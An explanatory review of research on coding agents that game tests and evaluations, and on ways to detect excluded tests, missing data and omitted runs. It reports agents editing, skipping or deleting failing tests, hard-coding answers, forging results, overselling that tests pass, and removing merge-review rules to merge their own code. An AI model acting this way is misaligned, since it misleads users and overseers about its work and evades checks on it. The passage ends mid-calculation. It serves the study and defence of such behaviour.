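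Further training can greatly change how often a model cheats. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran *ImpossibleBench* on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The model cheated on 3% of the LiveCodeBench tasks at first, and on 38% after they trained it in coding environments that rewarded hacking. Copies that had first learned a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, still learned to cheat.

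### How the set-up changes the rate

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, and all four prohibited changes to the tests. When the prompt added only that the agent should follow the description, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt also told agents to examine the tests critically, stop if one was flawed and not contort the code to pass it. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. Wording mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. The main results come from the strict prompts, so vague instructions can't explain them.

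The rates for OpenAI's models fell sharply when agents could end the task by asking for human help, instead of having to continue for the usual fixed number of turns. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

One GPT-5 run shows why stopping might matter. The altered test required an error code to equal two different words at once. GPT-5 wrote a correct program, noticed the contradiction, declined to edit the test and submitted its work, which scored zero. After five failed attempts, it wrote an error code that counts as equal to any word, and passed. Across all the models, though, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%, so repeated rejection isn't the main cause.

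Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and worked well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. But this did not stop agents from hard-coding answers.

### How much of the cheating involved changing tests

A language model sorted the successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks into four kinds. Agents modified the tests, wrote special code for particular tests, made a function count its calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or redefined equality, as GPT-5 did. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified tests in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheats, so they modified tests in less than 58%.

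Combining these shares with the main rates suggests that Opus 4.1 modified tests in at least 40% of its runs on the conflicting tasks, and GPT-5 in at most 31%. These figures are rough because the sorting pooled runs from two harnesses.

"Modifying" a test includes deleting, skipping and rewriting it, and Zhong and colleagues don't separate these. In their published example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty assertion in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and reported the change in its final summary. The test stayed in the count. The model broke an explicit instruction, but it left the user with working code and a test that now required the right behaviour. Modifying a test does more harm outside *ImpossibleBench*, because an agent that deletes an ordinary failing test leaves the bug in place.

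### Real coding sessions

The 8,600 real sessions in the Docent Team's August 2026 study came from Transluce's own work and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers. In 41% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, agents wrote almost all the code that users committed.

The team looked for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports, for example by reporting that tests pass when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening or bypassing a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. Examples include adding a skip marker, deleting a failing test, running only part of a required suite, skipping a code review, and switching off the automatic checks that run before a change is saved. These count as evasion even if the agent tells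 the user afterwards, but correcting a test that is wrong does not.

Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, and severe overselling in 1.8%. A case counted as severe if the agent acted blatantly or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live.

The researchers started with a rough description of each behaviour, which Claude Fable expanded into detailed instructions for the language model that reviewed the sessions. They edited the instructions, tried them on 100 random sessions, read the cases marked severe and revised the wording over several rounds. They also compared the results with their own hand labels for a small set of sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol then challenged each severe verdict by making the best case that the agent had done nothing wrong. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

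This process mainly guards against false accusations and may miss real cases. When Zhong and colleagues asked older Claude models to spot known cheating in the *ImpossibleBench* runs, the models caught 86–89% of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. A stronger judge should do better, but the Docent Team's rates could still be too low. The team also chose not to measure some omissions because they were so hard to establish.

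The 1.9% combines disabled tests with other ways of avoiding scrutiny, including merging code without authorisation, so it is not a rate of disabled tests alone. In one severe case, an agent removed the rules requiring a review and a passing check before a merge, merged its own code and then restored the rules. In another session, an agent turned off type checking, an automatic search for mismatched kinds of data, by adding a line to the files in two directories, including test files. It reasoned that this was quicker than fixing the errors. The tests could still run.

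Agents often claimed that tests were safe to leave out because they covered unrelated files or were already failing. The agents seldom confirmed this, so most of these cases remained ambiguous.

One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. The 1.9% rate also counts many sessions that contained no check an agent could evade, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher.

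### Tasks where agents can skip the verification

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could complete honestly, such as preparing data and training a model on it, or tracing a fault through a server's logs. Each kind of task has six steps, some of which require the agent to check earlier work. The tasks also offered shortcuts that resembled weaknesses in common evaluation set-ups, such as a grading script the agent can read.

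| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most common kind of exploit, at 31%, was "sequence manipulation", which combines skipping required checks with forging the results of earlier steps. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a machine-learning model and measure its accuracy. It read the grading script and saw that the script only checked for three numbers and a model file. It then made up plausible numbers and supplied an empty model file.

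Of Thaman's categories, "denial of evaluation" is the closest to excluding a whole run. It covers agents that try to crash the grader or make it time out. The benchmark scores such runs as failures, but Thaman still records the attempts.

All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder tasks, where the honest route typically required 23 tool calls instead of 12 and the shortcuts stayed the same. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible because extra difficulty in Thaman's tasks means more honest work, while no amount of honest work can pass an impossible task. An agent may also need to understand a complicated project before it can cheat.

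### Why the rates can't be compared directly

How often agents cheat can depend as much on the set-up as on the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Thaman cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by protecting the grading files and checking each step, with almost no loss of successful work. The evaluation group METR (2026) also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect the rate of cheating.

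| Study | Can the agent succeed honestly? | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, one-off SWE-bench tasks | No | Any pass | 39–76% for five models |
| *BAITBENCH* | Yes, but with a planted shortcut | Runs judged to be reward hacking | 57.1% |
| Thaman, standard tasks | Yes | Six kinds of exploit, successful or not | 0–13.9% |
| Docent Team, *SWE-chat* sessions | Usually | Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% |

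The highest and lowest rates could describe the same agent. Suppose an agent meets a check it can't easily satisfy in 1 session out of 20, and evades the check in 40% of those sessions. It would evade checks in 2% of all sessions. On a benchmark made up entirely of checks that no honest agent can satisfy, it would evade 40% of them. The benchmark rate is more useful for predicting what happens when an agent gets stuck, and the session rate for estimating how often users run into the problem.

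The studies also count different acts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looks for hard-coded answers and edited test files. The Docent Team includes skipped code reviews, which coding benchmarks like *EvilGenie* would not record. Thaman includes failed attempts to cheat, while *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful ones.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Findings conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that smarter models are becoming more resourceful at hacking coding benchmarks. An audit for the coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench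 Verified.

Rogero lists mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat less. *SpecBench* found less reward hacking in more capable models, but METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on breaking into simulated computer systems. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models didn't clearly do so more or less often.

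Rates vary most in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the data company Scale AI. The audit checked successful runs for deliberate exploits, which on SWE-bench Pro mostly meant finding the solution in the project's history.

| Developer | Earlier model | Middle model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, 24% | Fable 5, 73% | Fable 5.1, 11% |
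| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 68% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |

These rates cover only the tasks that a model passed. If a model stops looking up the answer to a task and then fails it, that task is no longer counted. Fable 5 had exploits on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed and Fable 5.1 on 4 of 36, a fall of 62 percentage points. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the two on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 had passed. Fable 5 had exploits on 24 of those, or 67%, so the missing tasks explain only about 7 points of the fall. The models also did not all have the same access to the internet and to project histories, which could account for more of the fall.

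Capability alone is a poor predictor of how often a model cheats. A more capable model can probably find more shortcuts, but its training affects whether it takes them. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of Thaman's tasks, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model but differed in their later training (R1-Zero's was all reinforcement learning), and their rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. AISI also concludes that training methods substantially affect how much models cheat.

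### Rates for exclusion alone

None of these studies measures the exclusion of failing tests separately from other reward hacking. The Docent Team's 1.9% is an upper limit on severe cases of disabled tests in the *SWE-chat* sessions, unless the judge missed some, but milder cases could be more common. The Scale AI audit and Cursor's figure mostly concern solutions that agents looked up.

The Qwen Team's rate for test-oracle tampering and Milanese and colleagues' rates for deleted tests don't measure how often agents remove failing tests without justification, because both can include other changes.

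To measure exclusion properly, researchers would need to list the scheduled tests before an agent starts, find the failing ones that no longer run when it finishes, and judge whether each removal was justified.

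## How can missing tests and data be prevented or detected?

The simplest way to find out whether an agent has excluded any tests is to add them up. Each test due to run should end up in exactly one of five groups:

planned = passed + failed + skipped + errored + missing

A test has errored if it stopped before it could check anything, for instance because a file wouldn't load. A test is missing if it is on the planned list but the test runner has no result for it.

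### Making the tests add up

Suppose a project has 200 tests and an agent reports that "all 180 pass". This may be true, but it leaves 20 tests unexplained. The test runner's record shows 180 passes, 12 skips and no failures or errors, so 8 tests seem to be missing. Checking the record against a list of the 200 names gives a different answer, because five of the tests that passed aren't on the list:

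| | By number | By name |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 180 | 175 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 |
| Skipped | 12 | 12 |
| Errored | 0 | 0 |
| Missing | 8 | 13 |
| Planned | 200 | 200 |

Matching tests by name gives a pass rate of 175/200, or 87.5%. The agent may only have renamed five tests, in which case a reviewer can pair the old names with the new ones and bring the count back to 180. Or it may have deleted five tests and written five easy ones. An agent that deleted 20 failing tests and wrote 20 trivial ones would show 200 passes out of 200. If "missing" is defined as whatever remains after subtraction, the totals nearly always add up, so matching totals prove very little.

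Someone has to list the expected tests before the agent starts and keep the list where the agent can't edit it. pytest can print the names of the tests it finds without running them. If the user later asks the agent to remove a feature, the user can take that feature's tests off the list and note why.

Test results should come from the test runner's record of a full run. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "All tests passed successfully" before the required check had run. In another session, 1 of 28 tests failed, and the agent then reran the file with one test excluded by name. Someone who saw only the second run couldn't tell whether the agent had fixed the failure or excluded the failing test. Partial runs can also hide honest mistakes. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Codex CLI found two broken tests in another part of the project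 only when it ran the whole suite.

Clinical trial reports give a similar count in a participant flow diagram, which shows how many people the researchers assigned to each group, how many they lost or excluded and why, and how many they analysed. For the Anturane trial, the drug group's column would show 813 patients assigned, 38 removed as ineligible and 775 analysed. Readers would see the removals, but not that 10 of the 38 had died. A count of tests can avoid this gap by including each missing test's last known result. Thirteen missing tests are much more suspicious if they were all failing when the agent started than if they were passing. Trial researchers often can't trace a lost patient, but an evaluator can also put a missing test back and run it.

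Matching names doesn't reveal weakened tests or hard-coded answers. Other measures cover some of these gaps:

| Measure | Deleted or skipped test | Weakened test | Hard-coded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tests by name | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Restoring the original tests | Reverses it | Reverses it | Misses it |
| Comparing test files | Finds it, unless a setting elsewhere excludes the test | Finds it | Misses it |
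| Planting bugs | Finds it if no other test catches the same bugs | Finds it on the same condition | Misses it |
| Held-out tests | Keep it from affecting the grade | Keep it from affecting the grade | Often find it |
| Model judge | Can find it if shown the edits | Can find it if shown the edits | Often finds it |

### Locking, restoring and separating tests

An evaluator can make test files read-only, which worked well in *ImpossibleBench* against a model that cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only test files are impractical when the work includes writing tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. Locking a test file also doesn't stop an agent from excluding a test through a setting stored elsewhere.

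An evaluator can instead let the agent edit anything and restore the original tests before grading, but this protects only the files that are restored. The grader in *FrogNano* restored only some of the test files, so changes to the others could still affect the score. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests agents on mathematical proofs that a computer can check, starts grading with a fresh, trusted copy of the whole project and adds only the agent's submission file and folder. Changes elsewhere, including to the settings or the list of statements to be graded, have no effect. This is safer because the evaluator doesn't have to foresee every file an agent might alter, but it is harder to apply to ordinary software, where a proper fix may involve files all over the project.

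The agent's code still has to run during grading, and it can interfere, for example by ending the test process early with the exit status for success. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) proposes SplitBench, a framework that runs the agent and the grader in separate environments with one defined channel between them. SplitBench aims to ensure that only the grader decides whether an attempt passes, and that a false report of success from the agent's code cannot produce a pass, even if that code controls the test environment.

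The benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) closes some smaller gaps. Its grading system stops any processes the agent left running and takes the grade from the grader's own output, not from a file the agent could edit. It does not rely on the project's version-control settings when it collects the agent's changes, because those settings could hide an edit.

None of this helps if the tests check too little. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The code had to count the notes it could not move from one record to another. The official test contained only one such note, and GPT-5.6 Sol's code simply returned the number 1. The grader restored the official test file before running it, but the agent hadn't changed that file, so the code still passed. Yao and colleagues don't claim the model meant to cheat, since the task description mentions "one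 failure".

### Checking whether the tests still catch bugs

Comparing the test files before and after a run reveals added skip markers and deleted assertions, but also many harmless edits. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* therefore screens only for assertions removed from existing tests, added skip markers, and cases where the agent's version passes but the original tests fail. It found no instances of the last two.

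Running the original tests on the agent's code is especially useful because it ignores edits that make no difference. An evaluator can also do the reverse and run the agent's tests on the original code. For the shop's refund bug, the results would be:

| | Agent fixes the bug | Agent skips the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests on the agent's code | All pass | Refund test fails |
| Agent's tests on the original code | Refund test fails | No failures |

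If none of the agent's tests fail on the original code, they can no longer detect the bug. The evaluator should compare the results by test name, since a new test may fail on the old code only because it calls a function that didn't exist yet.

Mutation testing extends this idea to bugs that a tester plants deliberately. The tester makes a small change to working code, such as turning a plus into a minus, and runs the suite. If a test that used to pass now fails, the suite has caught the bug. This is better than measuring coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing, because coverage is not strongly correlated with a suite's ability to find faults once the suite's size is taken into account (*Who Verifies the Builder?*, 2026). For example, a test with no assertions may run as much code as a good one.

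*SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that missed a planted bug in paperless-ngx, a program for storing documents. GPT-5.4 wrote the test for a function that processes incoming mail, using messages that the program had already processed. The bug replaced the whole function with a line that returned 0. Since 0 was the right answer for those messages, all three of the test's assertions still held.

Planted bugs don't reveal the deletion of a test that was already failing. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) first runs the tests without planted bugs, and counts a bug as caught only if it makes a previously passing test fail. A refund test that already fails can't catch anything under this rule, so deleting it doesn't change the result. To detect the deletion, the tester has to plant bugs in a correct version of the code, where the refund test passes. Benchmarks usually have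 a reference solution that can be used for this.

The share of planted bugs that a suite catches is also hard to interpret by itself. In the over-editing study, tests written or edited by agents caught 68.1%, and the held-out tests caught 77.1%. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) notes that some planted changes don't alter what the program does, so no test can catch them. Other missed bugs expose real gaps in the suite. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) found that a suite of twelve checks missed five of ten planted bugs. For three of the five, no check used an input on which the bug made a difference. The other two corrupted internal data that no check examined.

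Reviewers can learn more by planting the same bugs in the code before and after the agent edits the tests. If the original suite catches 80 out of 100 bugs and the edited suite catches 72 of those 80, a reviewer can investigate the eight it misses. Planted changes that no test could catch go undetected both times, so they don't affect the comparison.

### EvilGenie's comparison of three detectors

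*EvilGenie* evaluated held-out tests, model judges and file-edit detection on the same runs. According to the May 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard programming problems, with tests that the agents could read, edit and run. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10. The main comparison covers three products with models from 2025: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. People reviewed the runs that any detector flagged.

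Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three used rough rules that happened to suit the visible tests, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests missed another seven hacks. Four of those passed every test, and the other three never looked successful because they failed some of the visible tests.

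File-edit detection mostly found agents tidying up. Gemini deleted the test script five or six times (the paper gives both figures), always after a correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues count only one edit as a reward hack, in which Gemini removed the script's time limit after a failed attempt. Its final solution also passed the original script. Restoring the original script would therefore have revealed nothing wrong with the code in any of these cases.

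The model judges did best. GPT-5 read each problem and the final code. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. On the nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. Both misses involved an incorrect test, which the judge hadn't seen. For later experiments with other models, Gabor and colleagues stopped using held-out tests and relied on a GPT-5 judge.

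These results probably overstate the judge's accuracy. People spot-checked only some of the unflagged runs, so a hack that every detector missed would rarely be counted. The programs were also short, and older judges did much worse on *ImpossibleBench*'s larger projects. A judge can't detect a deleted test from the final code alone, so it also needs the list of edits or the transcript of the run.

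### Why SpecBench relies on held-out tests

*SpecBench* uses held-out tests for its main measure of reward hacking:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In its 30 tasks, agents build whole programs. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test may need all three at once. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

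The gap between visible and held-out test scores can expose blatant cheating. Asked to build a compiler for the programming language C, Codex used an existing compiler to work out the right output for each visible test and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the table over the real compiler because it used only visible scores.

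A large gap doesn't prove that an agent cheated. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests because the agent had built each feature separately, which Zhao and colleagues say was not deliberate. In a separate test that didn't use *SpecBench*, they examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which its developers' test suite did not include.

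Gabor and colleagues want to know whether an agent cheated, so they value held-out tests less, because an honest program that misses an unusual case would raise a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues count that failure because they measure how far the visible score overstates the quality of the software. Their measure is useful, but "reward hacking gap" is a misleading name for it because it includes honest failures.

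*EvilGenie* picks its held-out tests at random from the same pool as the visible tests, so a shortcut that works on one set often works on the other. *SpecBench* deliberately makes its held-out tests more demanding. Its reference programs average 19,500 lines, which makes it harder for a judge to read everything.

Held-out tests protect the grade from exclusion because an agent can't delete a test it has never seen. Showing agents harder tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

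### FrogNano's detectors

Reading every run closely is expensive, so Kim and colleagues used two stages. Simple rules searched the commands, edits and final claims in 2,499 runs and selected 546. Language models then reviewed those runs. The detectors have 17 numbered categories, 11 of which can lead to a verdict of reward hacking. Several of the categories concern tests:

| Code | Behaviour | Treatment |
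|---|---|---|
| RH6 | Weakening a test that the grader will replace | Hack, but ineffective |
| RH7 | Weakening a test that the grader will keep | Hack |
| RH9 | Submitting changes to test files only | Hack, usually ineffective |
| RH10 | Adding a skip or expected-failure marker to an existing test | Hack |
| RH11 | Changing which tests the runner finds or selects, or how assertions work | Hack |
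| RH12 | Claiming that tests pass without a passing run | Recorded only |
| RH17 | Offering a new test that can't fail as evidence | Recorded only |

Most of the other categories cover looking up the fix or writing code that avoids the reported error without repairing the fault. Deleting a test has no category of its own but would usually fall under RH6 or RH7, which include deleted assertions.

RH10 exempts scratch tests, which an agent writes to reproduce a bug and then throws away. This is sensible, because such tests were never on the planned list. But if the user has asked for new tests, an agent could write one, see it fail and skip it without breaking the rule, which covers only tests that already existed. An evaluator can close this gap by adding the requested tests to the planned list.

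RH17 covers cases like a test from a scikit-learn run that required every value to be at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of every number. The agent probably meant "and" instead of "or". Kim and colleagues record such tests separately because they may be honest mistakes.

The reviewers confirmed only 31 of the 546 selected runs as hacks, or 5.7%. Kim and colleagues had made the first stage deliberately broad. They also told the reviewing models that a false accusation was worse than no verdict, so 31 may be too low. Thirty-one hacks in 2,499 runs is 1.2%, but the paper elsewhere gives attempt rates of 2.5% and 3.07%. It also reports that no hack led to a solved task, but the run in its worked example earned the full reward, and the reviewers classed it as an effective hack.

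### Auditing the runs that pass

Yao and colleagues look for faults that the official tests missed. Their system, TestJack, audits each passing run in several steps:

1. It makes three copies of the project, one with the agent's change, one with the reference solution and one with neither.
2. An auditing model lists what the task description requires and notes which requirements the official tests cover.
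3. The model examines the agent's code for hard-coded answers, tampering with the grader and ordinary mistakes.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that the reference solution passes and the agent's code fails.
5. A second model rejects any test that demands something the task description doesn't require.

The unmodified copy shows which official tests pass without any fix. Those tests provide no evidence about the agent's work. A run fails the audit if at least one valid new test fails on its code. Anyone can rerun that test, so the verdict doesn't depend only on a model's assessment.

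The audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) across five benchmarks, which reduced the overall share of solved tasks from 50.6% to 33.2%. The rejection rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's tests were written specifically to avoid this weakness. A rejected run has a fault in its code whether or not the agent took a shortcut, so the 34.4% is not a cheating rate.

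TestJack discards tests that the reference solution fails, so it loses valid tests of any required feature the solution lacks. The audit also covers only runs that passed, so it can lower a score but can't raise one by finding good code that the official tests wrongly rejected.

A cheaper version of TestJack audits a few runs of each task in depth and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the faulty runs for about 15% of the cost, but only 49.2% of the runs it rejected also failed the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. In 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, most of the models had skipped a requirement that the description never stated.

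### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 as a judge missed two of about a dozen hacks and wrongly flagged three of roughly 300 honest submissions, so about three-quarters of the submissions it flagged were hacks. If the same judge reviewed 100,000 runs that included only 100 hacks, it would catch about 83 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest runs. Only 8% of the runs it flagged would be hacks.

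Comparing files can produce false alarms. In about 200 of 220 submissions for the documentation tool Sphinx, Kim and colleagues found configuration file changes that had been made before the agent started. An evaluator should therefore compare the result with the copy the agent started from, not with the published version of the project. The comparison can also flag legitimate changes, such as the three test repairs in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*.

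A false alarm does little harm if it only leads someone to rerun the original test. It does more harm if it leads to automatic rejection of the work or an accusation of cheating. Broad rules are therefore suitable for choosing which runs to inspect, but rejecting work or alleging cheating requires stronger evidence, such as the failure of an original test that should still pass.

### Data rows and experiment logs

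The same accounting works for data:

rows received = rows analysed + rows removed under each rule + rows that failed to load

An analyst should match rows by an identifier, because merging two tables can duplicate some rows and drop others without changing the total. In the earlier example of a shop's checkout pages, the agent analysed 16,000 of 20,000 visits. Comparing the two counts shows that 4,000 visits are missing, and their dates show that they all came from two days. These checks can't show whether the reasons for removing those days were fair.

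The agent should work on a copy of the data and save removed rows in a separate file, with a reason for each. Comparing the remaining rows with the original file can also reveal changed values, which are the data equivalent of weakened tests.

For experiments, the harness should log each run when it starts, before anyone knows the result, and add the outcome later. Kim and colleagues give a good example of reporting missing records. They compared two versions of their model on 500 tasks with three random seeds each, and stated that 1,497 of the 1,500 possible pairs of runs had records for both versions. In a related comparison, they counted failed attempts without a record as failures in the solve rate, but left them out of the average number of steps because there were no steps to count.

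Adding up the rows of a published table can also show that data is missing. *SpecBench* lists 596 runs with Codex, 516 with Claude Code and 800 with OpenCode, which makes 1,912, but gives a total of 2,046. The totals for computing time and cost also exceed the sums of their rows, so the table may leave out a group of 134 runs. This table reports resources, not test results, but the same check would reveal runs missing from a table of scores.

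A log of runs doesn't show how an agent obtained its result. *Rewardhackingagents* (2026), a benchmark for machine-learning experiments, also records which files the agent opens and what changes it makes to the code. These records can show whether the agent changed how its score is calculated or used the test data for training.

Exploratory analysis has no planned number of cases, because nobody knows beforehand how many analyses the agent will try. A log can still record the number of attempts, including those the agent never reports.

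## How much does a score change when failed runs are left out?

Evaluators also leave cases out, and the effect on the score depends on how many runs they exclude and how those runs would have ended. Few evaluators publish the number of excluded runs, though it is easy to record. They usually don't know how those runs would have ended, but they can use a short calculation to find how far off the score could be.

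### How evaluation code handles failures

*Rollout Cards* audited the code of 50 repositories as of April 2026, looking at how they handled crashed runs, unreadable answers and grader breakdowns. None of the repositories showed its failures beside the headline score. Masters and colleagues classed 31 entries as dropping failures, 11 as absorbing them and 9 as logging them elsewhere.

Those labels are looser than they sound. Masters and colleagues sorted the entries by how seriously each could mislead a reader, not by whether the score comes out too high or too low:

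| Code | What it does | Audit's label |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Averages only the tasks that didn't crash | Drops |
| aider | Counts a crashed task as a failure | Drops |
| SWE-bench | Removes tasks for which the agent submitted an empty patch (no changes to the code) | Absorbs |
| VisualWebArena | Removes tasks when the grading model's reply is unreadable | Absorbs |
| HELM | Leaves missing results out of the average but keeps them in the full output | Logs |

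WebArena's rule raises the score if the crashed tasks would mostly have failed, while aider's rule can only lower it, so the 31 entries are not a count of inflated scores. Masters and colleagues chose well-known repositories by category, so the audit's proportions may not hold for evaluation code in general.

Different programs can also count the same fault differently. Masters and colleagues traced how four programs would handle a timeout in the container (the isolated environment for a task) during testing on SWE-bench. The official program counts the task as failed. Another may retry the task and record a pass. The other two can leave the task out of the file they submit for grading, which removes it from the denominator.

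Masters and colleagues rescored two public sets of SWE-bench Verified results from the same version of GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, running in two agent programs, SWE-agent and Agentless. SWE-agent had submitted no patch on 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless on only 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as failures, and by 13.3 if they are left out. These gaps imply that leaving them out raises SWE-agent's score from about 23% to 26%, while Agentless stays at about 39%. The 15.6-point gap is fairer, because an agent that submits nothing has normally failed the task.

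Other scoring choices can change a score more than missing runs do. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the same archived submissions score 34.2% if beating the median competitor is enough to pass, and 13.3% if only a gold medal counts.

### A record of what each score omits

Masters and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a "rollout card" with their results. It contains a record of every run, including the task, the agent's actions, the files it produced and how the run ended. If a run crashes, the crash is recorded as its final status, whereas many current programs leave such errors out of the log. The card also lists the rule used to compute the score from these records.

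Each score comes with a "drops manifest", which lists:

- the parts of the record that the score used
- any filters or exclusions
- any details that the score merged together
- the kinds of later analysis that the score can't support

Suppose an evaluator plans 500 runs and the grading environment fails to start for 20 of them. The manifest would show that the score used the final results of 480 runs, excluded the other 20 because of the failed start, and ignored how long each run took. A reader who disagrees with the exclusion could count the 20 runs as failures and recalculate the score.

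Software can fill in part of the manifest by logging which rows and fields the scoring program reads, but the evaluator still has to declare which claims the score can't support. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that a card doesn't prevent selective reporting, since someone could leave an embarrassing batch of runs off it. Publishing a list of planned runs before the first one starts would expose the omission.

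### OpenAI's 477 tasks

OpenAI gave a simple version of this disclosure in April 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and explains that the score leaves out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions could not run on the company's infrastructure. If those 23 count as failures, the score falls to 52.1%:

54.6% × 477/500 = 52.1%

The announcement also names all 23 tasks, so another developer can score its own model on the same 477. Comparing scores on those 477 is fairer than adjusting the total.

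The omission hardly affects OpenAI's comparison between its own models, because the note applies to every model in that row of results. GPT-4o scored 33.2%, so GPT-4.1 led by 21.4 points. Counting the 23 tasks as failures for both models reduces the lead to 20.4 points. If GPT-4o had solved all 23 and GPT-4.1 none, GPT-4.1 would still lead by 15.8 points.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks, while Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 and its later models on all 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, also excluded 16 tasks. It says excluding tasks is fairly common among developers and lists ordinary causes, such as tests that need a network connection.

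OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT‑5's score as 74.9%, but this leaves out 23 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, so a competitor that scored 73% on the full benchmark could be ahead or behind.

OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, more because of faulty tests than missing tasks. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Choosing tasks this way is good for finding tests that reject correct code, but much worse for finding tests that accept wrong code, because a model tends to pass those tasks.

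### How far off the score could be

The range for GPT-5 comes from a calculation that works for any pass rate. Suppose an evaluator plans N runs, excludes a share m of them and finds a pass rate of p among the rest. The evaluator has counted (1 − m)N runs, and p(1 − m)N of those passed. The mN excluded runs would have added at least 0 passes and at most mN. Dividing by N gives:

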